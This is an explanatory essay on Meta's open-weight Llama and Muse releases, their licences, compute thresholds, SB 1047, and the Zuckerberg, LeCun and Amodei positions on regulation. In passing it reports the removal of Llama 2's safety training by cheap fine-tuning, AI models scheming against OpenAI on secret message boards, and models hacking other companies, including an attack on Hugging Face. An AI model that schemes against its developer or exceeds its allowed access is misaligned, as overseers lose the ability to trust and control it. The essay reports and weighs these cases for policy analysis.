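# Meta's leaders on open-weight AI, compute thresholds and regulation

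## What Meta has released, and what compute thresholds measure

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and is its chief executive. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two others for work on neural networks, set up Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013 and was the company's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start his own firm. Both men have argued publicly against laws that would make it harder to release powerful AI models for anyone to download. Meta has released models this way on a larger scale than any other big US company. The laws mostly put duties on a model's developer, which makes them a poor fit for Meta because a developer no longer controls a model once others can download it.

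### Open weights and open source

A language model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets others use the model only through an app or an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, cut off a customer, fix a fault quickly or retire the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights.

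Nobody can take such a release back. Meta can delete its own download page, but existing copies keep working, and Meta cannot make their owners install a corrected version. Owners can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, a set of contract terms that is somewhat enforceable against a company with assets and lawyers but very hard to enforce against an anonymous user.

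Meta has called most of its open-weight language models "open source", and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) objects. This non-profit has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998. The definition rules out licences that discriminate against any group of users or field of use, and Meta's Llama licences did both. In October 2024 the OSI added a definition for AI, which also requires developers to publish the training code and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta answered that there is no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions do not fit today's models.

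The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless the model is in the Act's highest risk class. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for this exemption if its licence sets extra conditions for users above a certain scale. Meta has used this type of clause since 2023.

### What a compute threshold counts

Lawmakers wanted a way to pick out the most powerful models before anyone had tested them. They settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Researchers usually estimate it like this:

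training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In training, working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token. The formula leaves out some smaller operations but is usually close to the actual total.

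Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the model, gives the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a little over a third of the former US threshold of 10²⁶. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Those duties took effect in August 2025 and remain in force, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, including Llama 3.1. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models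 above 10²⁶ FLOP to report their training activities, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Newer models complicate the sum. Many of them are "mixtures of experts", in which only some of the parameters work on any given token, and for these the estimate uses the active parameters alone. Applied to Meta's own published figures, the formula gives these results:

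| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (February 2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
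| Llama 4 Behemoth (unreleased) | 288 billion | at least 30 trillion | at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

Meta trained Maverick with about a seventeenth of the compute it used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet Maverick scored higher on most of the tests for which Meta published results for both. Some of the reduction comes from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth, but Maverick's row includes none of Behemoth's compute. Whether a regulator should add it depends on how the law defines training.

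### The Llama models, 2023 to 2025

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted them for download on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but the files had already spread too widely for the notices to stop them circulating.

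Llama 2, released in July 2023, was the first Llama model that Meta made available for commercial use. The licence was free, but two of its conditions drew most of the criticism. Any company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for separate permission, which affected only a few very large firms. Nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a competing language model. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version, one of four sizes, because it had not had time to test it for safety.

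According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the Llama 3 licence of April 2024 kept both conditions and added a label, "Built with Meta Llama 3", for public products. With Llama 3.1 that July, Meta dropped the ban on improving other models. Developers could now distil from the 405-billion-parameter model, then the strongest open-weight model available, provided that the resulting model's name began with "Llama".

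Meta's use policy for Llama 3 forbids military work, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure, and its policy for Llama 4 keeps the same bans. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. A licence that forbids whole fields of work and exempts one government falls short of the OSI's definition of open source.

Meta released its first Llama models that could process images under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), dated 25 September 2024. In the accompanying use policy, it withheld rights to these multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. They could still use the text-only versions, and European customers could use products that others had built on the multimodal models. Meta released Llama 3.3, a text-only model, in December 2024.

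Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025. All Llama 4 models were multimodal, so the same exclusion barred EU developers from using any of them. At the same time, Meta previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion total parameters that it said was still in training, but never released it.

### Muse: closed first, then partly open

Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came a year later from a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 in its own app and website and offered an API preview to selected users. It was the first of Meta's main language models since Llama 2 to be released without open weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it Meta's first AI model of any kind without them, but Meta had also withheld the speech generator Voicebox in 2023. Muse Spark was much closer to the leading models than Meta's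 earlier models had been. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, against 57 for the two models tied at the top, according to *Life After Llama*, an account of Meta's change of strategy. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

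Two closed updates followed. Meta announced version 1.1 on 9 July in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, and on 5 August it launched a coding agent that ran on version 1.2, as described in Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026).

Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open Muse model, on 10 August. The model is small enough to run on a personal computer with a single graphics card, and Meta said that more open-weight models would come soon, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model to 30 billion parameters and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard, OSI-approved software licence allows anyone to use, alter and sell the work for any purpose, with no limit on the number of users. No Llama model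 had such permissive terms. Meta and the OSI therefore have no remaining dispute over this model's licence, though the OSI's AI definition also asks for training code and data information.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta reports running it on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. The equipment is expensive, but a small office could buy it, and nobody outside would see what the model was doing. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, describes the model as Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training to make up for the loss of the guardrails on Meta's own services. The engineers call it "a top open source choice for safety",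 while the main announcement uses the term "open-weight".

The claim in Meta's title covers only US models. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, notes that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 85 for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. On a test of tool use, it beat every rival that Meta listed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it behind Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, overall, but still considers it the strongest American open model by a wide margin.

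It is hard to tell from outside whether Muse Spark Open is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, Meta had published neither a parameter count nor a complete token count for Muse Spark by July 2026, and the October announcement supplied only the parameter count. With 42 billion active parameters, the estimate crosses the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Meta reported roughly that many for Scout, the smaller of the two Llama 4 models, so Muse Spark Open could plausibly be above or below it. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly 400 trillion tokens, which is unlikely, although the formula does not count reinforcement learning, a growing part of training.

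### The Muse Model License

Meta went back to writing its own licence for Muse Spark Open. It says the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Riley reports that developers may adapt the model and ship it inside their own software at no charge, but a company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month across the whole business, which would be twelve times as high. Riley's version is more specific, and Lambert may have carried his figure over from the 2025 licence of an earlier Kimi model, which has a matching clause. A company near the limit would have to check the licence itself.

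On either reading, Meta has changed whom it charges. The 700-million-user clause in the Llama licences kept the model from Meta's largest rivals. The new clause applies to cloud firms whose business is running other people's models. Meta lists several of these firms as launch partners. Lambert attributes the change to developers of open models now wanting a share of the revenue from reselling them.

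The remaining terms are similar to Llama's. Products need a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta bars military and critical-infrastructure uses. Users must request access before downloading the model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the software vendor Mixpeek. Lambert considers the use policy alone enough to make the model "extremely not open-source" by software-industry standards. He also raises a more practical problem: the terms cover the model's outputs and anything built from it, which leaves developers unsure whether they can safely train other models on text it generates. He notes that almost no one complied with earlier labelling rules, and he expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. If he is right, the licence will matter most to large companies, which Meta has more reason to sue.

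### What stays closed

Three days before it opened Muse Spark, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as the company's most capable models. Meta offered them through its API and its coding agent. Lambert classes both as closed and ranks them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Meta's next release, on 9 November, was Muse Ember, which *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes as built for the routine work that AI agents repeat all day. Meta released it through the API too, at $0.10 per million input tokens, so the company evidently does not open all its small models.

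Meta made the weights of its Llama models, from Llama 2 to Llama 4, available to download at launch. With Muse Spark, the original model had been in use for 190 days, and version 1.2 for 71, before anyone outside Meta could download a version. By then Meta had replaced 1.2 with version 1.3 and launched Wonder. Meta put almost no conditions on the 30-billion-parameter Glimmer, but released the far stronger Muse Spark Open under a custom contract. Two open releases in ten weeks are too few to establish a settled policy, and Meta could still release Wonder's weights. If it waited as long as it did with version 1.2, it would release them around 22 December 2026, so their absence in early December is little evidence that Meta means to keep Wonder closed.

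## Zuckerberg's case for open release, 2024 to 2026

Zuckerberg set out his main argument in a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. A year later, he made openness conditional in a short memo. In August 2026, he published a 6,500-word essay that rebuilt his case around the balance of power.

### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg began his case with Unix, an operating system that big technology companies once sold in competing closed versions. Linux, which anyone could alter for free, displaced them because it was cheaper, more adaptable, and more secure, since so many people inspected it. He expected AI to develop the same way and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they were not.

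The comparison between Llama and Linux works better for cost than for security. A programmer can read Linux's code, find a faulty line and send in a correction. Nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights, although outside researchers can test how a model behaves. Improvements to Llama are also harder to pool. Thousands of people contribute to Linux, while Meta alone paid to train Llama, and developers who fine-tuned it ended up with separate models.

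His case to developers was more practical. With the weights, a company can train a model on its own data, keep sensitive records on its own machines and avoid depending on a supplier that might change its prices or terms. He said running Llama 3.1 405B cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Few people dispute the practical case. Dario Amodei, who runs Meta's closed-model rival Anthropic, agreed in the company's July 2026 statement that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

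Zuckerberg openly acknowledged Meta's own interest in open release. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's platform again. He also wrote that giving models away would not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business. That was true in 2024, but Meta now sells access to its Muse models. If it released the weights of its best one without conditions, cloud firms could compete with Meta by selling access to the same model.

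On safety, he separated unintentional harm from intentional harm. Unintentional harm is harm the user didn't intend, such as when a model gives bad medical advice. He included catastrophic scenarios in this category, such as a model that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense, and argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer against all of these. For intentional harm, he thought developers should look at uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with what that person could find through a search engine. If individuals did gain dangerous abilities from AI, he expected larger institutions to contain them. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his reasoning that governments with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute".

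The remaining concern was hostile states, above all China. Zuckerberg thought closing American models would not stop China from getting them, because it is good at espionage, the weights fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies have weak security. He expected that if models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while startups and universities would not.

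### The 2025 memo and earnings call

Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns". He said Meta would therefore have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

An analyst asked him about this on Meta's earnings call that day. According to Meta's (2025) transcript, he answered that his thinking had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always released some models and kept others closed, and he expected it to keep producing leading open ones. But some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, he added, so sharing them might mostly help competitors. He also said that real superintelligence would bring "a whole different set of safety concerns".

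Meta had kept some models closed before. But in the letter Zuckerberg had cited competition and safety as reasons to release models, and on the call he cited both as reasons to hold them back. Engadget pointed out the contrast with 2024, when he had dismissed the worry about giving up a technical advantage. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read the memo as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. The closed launch of Muse Spark the following April fits that reading.

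His point about size is weaker now. Muse Spark Open has about twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1, but Meta named seven companies that offered it through their own services on the first day, so their customers don't need to own the hardware.

### The 2026 essay: safety through balance of power

By August 2026 Zuckerberg's main argument had shifted from developers to centralization. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* he argued that the main danger is a small group, or an AI system, holding superintelligence alone. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk that others were raising (*Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, 2026).

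He supported this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better representation. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their systems and become safer.

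In the lawyer example, Zuckerberg assumes that equal access brings equal ability, but he contradicts this elsewhere in the essay. He expects police and armies to get "significantly more intelligence from the same models" because they have more computing power, and he plans to auction extra compute to Meta's users. A rich litigant could therefore use the same model to prepare a better case. Zuckerberg could reply that the gap would still be smaller than today's, since many people now have no lawyer.

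He then argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and one system would have to put some people's values first. He concluded that safety requires many agents, each serving its own user, that compete with and restrain one another. He considered an agent aligned if it shares its user's goals, rather than its maker's, within legal and safety limits.

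This answers whose values an AI should follow, but does much less to show that developers can make an AI follow anyone's. If they can't, wide distribution produces many uncontrolled systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, makes a similar objection in Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He points to recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's, hacked other companies, and asks why Meta thinks anyone could control something far more capable. Zuckerberg's answer is that people won't trust agents that act against them, so by the time billions rely on agents, developers must have solved alignment. But users can only reject the failures they notice, and Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, cites OpenAI models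 that had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, objects to the idea of serving each user's goals, asking what happens when a user's goal is to harass or oppress others. Zuckerberg's "legal and safety boundaries" are meant to restrain such users, but Meta can enforce them only on its own services, and users can remove them from an open-weight model.

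Zuckerberg himself raised a harder problem. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's compute. Suppose it controls a share *f* of that compute and becomes *m* times as efficient, while everyone else stays where they were. It outweighs the rest combined when

*f* × *m* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1 / (1 + *m*)

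With *m* = 100, just under 1% of the world's compute is enough. Zuckerberg's remedy is for companies to build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the great majority of it to people's own goals. But with a hundredfold gain, holding a majority of the hardware protects nobody unless the improved methods spread quickly. The balance therefore depends on his expectation that AI innovations will spread within months and his guess that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time.

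Zuckerberg concluded that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". Even if they had responsible reasons, he argued, they would be moving toward a single superintelligence that nothing else could check.

### What he asked governments to do

Zuckerberg made these requests and proposals in the essay:

- Labs should give the government training checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that is still in training, and lend it engineers to fix weaknesses in critical systems.
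- The government should work closely with labs and not apply a "rigid process and review timeline" to every release.
- The US should keep its export controls on advanced chips.
- It should not restrict foreign open-weight models, and should instead remove obstacles for American ones, including limits on training data.
- It should protect distillation.
- It should control dangerous physical materials, speed up the approval of new medicines, and make it easier to build power plants and data centres.

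Zuckerberg named no compute threshold. He warned that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk, but accepted that a longer delay might be safer when the lead is large. He therefore allows for some delays but opposes a fixed rule that imposes them.

Newton says the requests "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests", and several do. Meta wants to build data centres and train on more data, and it would gain from the right to learn from stronger models. The request to leave foreign models alone is an exception, because a ban on Chinese models would remove Muse Spark Open's strongest competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed labs, for their part, stand to benefit if regulators scrutinise open weights more closely.

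### Anthropic's rival position

Two weeks before the essay, Meta signed an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposed premature restrictions on open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the push began after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

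Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is an authoritarian government with the world's strongest AI, and the most dangerous case might be a model that China trains in secret for its army and security services. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not address that threat or stop criminals and terrorists, because the ban would apply to "legitimate US businesses".

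Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He and Zuckerberg agree on chip controls and on leaving Chinese open models legal. They disagree about distillation and about whether a model should have to pass a test before release. Such a rule could restrict open models more than closed ones, because a developer can't withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Amodei says that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and that researchers may find ways to make them safer.

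### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Zuckerberg's case is strongest in cybersecurity. Attackers will have capable models regardless of the law, and small organisations need tools they can afford and adapt. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. Zuckerberg noted that Hugging Face then used open models to patch its systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the attack involved no open weights, which makes it evidence against trusting closed labs to contain the danger.

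After finding a flaw, defenders still have to install the fix everywhere, because an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Zuckerberg seems to accept this, since he wants the government to have models early and perhaps "some period of advantage" in using them. An open release permanently ends that advantage, so its timing matters.

Defenders of openness reply that restrictions remove a capability only from people who obey them. The Next Web points out that Anthropic argued much the same in June 2026, when a US export-control order led it to switch off two of its models worldwide. The company objected that other models already offered the same capability. This is a good argument for releasing a model that matches what people can already download, but not for releasing the first open model to reach a new level of danger.

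Zuckerberg's argument is harder to apply to biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. Giving defenders more compute would not remove that delay. Zuckerberg replied that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would rather control the physical ingredients than the knowledge, and would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples".

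The two men disagree here partly about facts. Zuckerberg's approach could work even with very capable open models if governments can control the necessary materials, but not if those materials are as easy to get as Amodei fears. Waiting for examples of harm is also a poor fit for open weights, because Meta cannot recall a model after the first attack. Newton objects more broadly that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The worry also applies to existing models. In its safety report on the original Muse Spark, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological capabilities as likely "high risk" before safeguards.

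### Theft, Chinese models and distillation

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument about theft supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. A state that steals a model has good reasons to guard its copy, whereas a public release also reaches criminals and small groups that could never have stolen it. His better point was that if China gets the model either way, closing it mainly hurts startups and universities. This is persuasive for models that give small groups little help in causing mass harm. For more dangerous models, it overlooks the people Amodei worries about, who could use them to cause such harm.

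Meta had released Llama openly, so China's army had little need to steal it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and that one outdated American model was irrelevant given China's own investment in AI. The case is good evidence that a licence does not restrain a foreign army. The evidence of military harm is weak, because the researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogue records and did not say whether anyone had put the tool into service.

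Since then Chinese developers have taken the lead in open weights, though the best closed American models remain ahead. Lambert estimates that, without two American releases in October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. This fits Zuckerberg's warning that America could lose its lead if its companies kept their models closed. But Meta released its main models openly until 2025 and fell behind anyway, so the Chinese lead doesn't show that openness would have preserved America's.

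Amodei attributes part of China's progress to distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. A company can distil a closed model by sending it many requests and collecting the answers, without seeing the weights. If he is right, rivals still have an important way to catch up when the weights are closed, as Zuckerberg would expect. But Amodei wants the government to deter distillation, while Zuckerberg defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

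Meta has not applied that principle consistently to its own models, given the limits its licences have put on the use of their outputs.

### Does Meta meet the essay's standard?

Two months after the essay, Meta launched Muse Wonder without open weights. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the company had not said whether it would publish them. Whether this conflicts with the essay depends on what "keeping them for themselves" means.

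If Zuckerberg meant only that companies should not keep models for their own use, Meta meets that standard, because anyone can pay to use Wonder. But OpenAI and Anthropic also meet it whenever they put a model on sale, so on this reading his argument applies only to unreleased models, not to all closed ones. If he meant that people should have power over the models they depend on, Meta falls short. It can change Wonder, raise its price or cut off a customer, and it can see how people use the model unless it builds the private mode that Zuckerberg has promised for its agents.

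The best defence of Meta is that Zuckerberg's essay promised only to resume releasing "some" open-source models. He also promised everyone access to superintelligence, free or at an affordable price, which a company can provide from its own servers. He wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy it, and he gave Meta's board a role in releases. But the checks he describes depend on many independent systems, and a billion agents running on one company's closed model are not independent of that company. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that also supports open-source AI, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even if they were fully open.

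## LeCun's case against compute thresholds and AI doom arguments

LeCun reached much the same policy position as Zuckerberg, but for different reasons. Zuckerberg wants many superintelligences to hold one another in check, while LeCun thinks nobody yet knows how to build one. He regards today's language models as a way of spreading knowledge, and he expects laws aimed at the models to do more damage than the models themselves.

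### Regulating products, not research

LeCun set out this position at a hearing in September 2023 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023). He compared language models to the software underneath the internet, which does little until someone builds a product on it. When the chairman asked whether companies should do all their own testing, LeCun replied "that's why we have regulations", and gave driver-assistance systems and software that reads medical scans as examples. He thought governments should check such products when they go on sale and leave the basic technology open. He wanted to keep open models from being "regulated out of existence", but did not want the law to require open release.

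LeCun's prepared statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), was milder than what he says now. In it he accepted that not every model "can or should be open sourced", praised the White House's voluntary safety commitments, and offered to work with regulators on testing standards.

LeCun was already firmly against regulating research and development. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports his warning that it would lead to regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. He also addressed a post to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, and to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to The Decoder, he wrote that calls to regulate research imply that the people doing it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

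Andrew Ng, who founded Google's Brain research team, illustrates the distinction with an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He would regulate the blender and the bomb, not the motor. This approach works well for companies that sell products, but someone who downloads a model to write malware isn't selling anything, so a product regulator has nothing to inspect. LeCun answered at the hearing that people with good intentions outnumber those with bad ones, have more resources, and can use AI to defend themselves.

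### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, put duties on the developers of models regardless of how anyone used them, an approach LeCun opposed. The version the legislature passed that August covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new model, with a new responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

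Both limits were high. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest release, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill covered no model that Meta had released. For a model of that size, the fine-tuning limit works out at

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹) ≈ 12 trillion tokens

which is about four-fifths of what Meta used to train the original. Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale.

According to Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, the developer of a covered model would have had to:

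- protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and review it every year;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent it;
- keep the ability to shut the model down;
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state.

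The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers most, since they cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. Legislators amended the bill to limit the duty to models under the developer's control. Bengio, defending the bill in Fortune (2024), said they had designed this exception so that open-source developers could comply. Other amendments added the $10 million fine-tuning limit, dropped a proposed new regulatory division and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care".

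LeCun still opposed the bill. In a post of 12 July 2024, which Fortune (2024) reproduces, he wrote that it "would essentially kill open source AI". His main reason was liability. The month before, he had argued that if developers are held liable for bad uses of products built on their technology, they will stop distributing it, which would hurt academic research and start-ups. The August amendments did not remove this problem, because the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over any version of a covered model that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Researchers had stripped the safeguards from a Llama 2 model for under $200.

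This would have affected start-ups and universities indirectly. None of them trains $100 million models, but many depend on companies that do. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the critics' fear that Meta would stop releasing weights, leaving start-ups with nothing to build on. LeCun had told the Senate that academic AI researchers were already short of computing power.

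Wiener replied, in an interview with Lawfare, that people can already sue AI developers, so the bill created no new category of risk. That is only partly convincing, since the law scholar Kevin Frazier agreed in a later Lawfare discussion that the bill would have let the government act against a developer before any specific harm occurred. The Institute for Law & AI published an argument for going further and making developers strictly liable (liable even when they have taken care) for harms from a model's unpredictable abilities, because otherwise developers keep the profits while the public bears the risk.

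Whether SB 1047 would have ended open release depends on how courts would have interpreted "reasonable care." A developer whose model could not help anyone cause mass casualties would have faced testing and paperwork. If $200 of fine-tuning could make a model capable of that, its developer would have been legally safest keeping the weights private, which the bill's supporters would have considered a success. LeCun's fear is most plausible for models between these two cases, because nobody could have predicted how a court would judge them, and Meta's lawyers might well have advised against releasing any of them.

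On 9 September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, citing the risk of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Hinton endorsed their letter. Two days later LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", as VentureBeat reported. He has been more right about the lead than about the difficulty of the next steps. Chinese developers closed much of the gap within a few months, but language models also improved far faster than he expected.

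Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting and was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. His objection about high-risk settings is close to LeCun's view, but his objection about small models is an argument for regulating more of them.

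### Does training compute measure danger?

LeCun objects to regulating models at all, whether by compute or any other measure. Others have made a more technical case against compute thresholds. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* that developers would respond to a limit on training by using more compute to run the model, linking several specialised models together, or training more efficiently. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the existing thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

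Efficiency is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held, a model equal to one that took 10²⁶ operations at the time of the veto would, two years later, have taken

10²⁶ × (½)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

A fixed threshold therefore misses more each year. SB 1047's cost test would have made this worse. If the price of computing fell by half from $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, a developer could have used 2 × 10²⁶ operations without spending more than $100 million, and the model would have stayed outside the law. From 2027, the state could have changed the compute figure but not removed the cost test.

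Another difficulty is deciding which compute to count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four ways around a compute threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing one through distillation and similar methods, enlarging one that is already trained, and using more compute when the model runs. For example, Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from another model, Behemoth. If a regulator included Behemoth's compute, Maverick's total would be about 25 times as high and would move from well below the EU's threshold to well above it.

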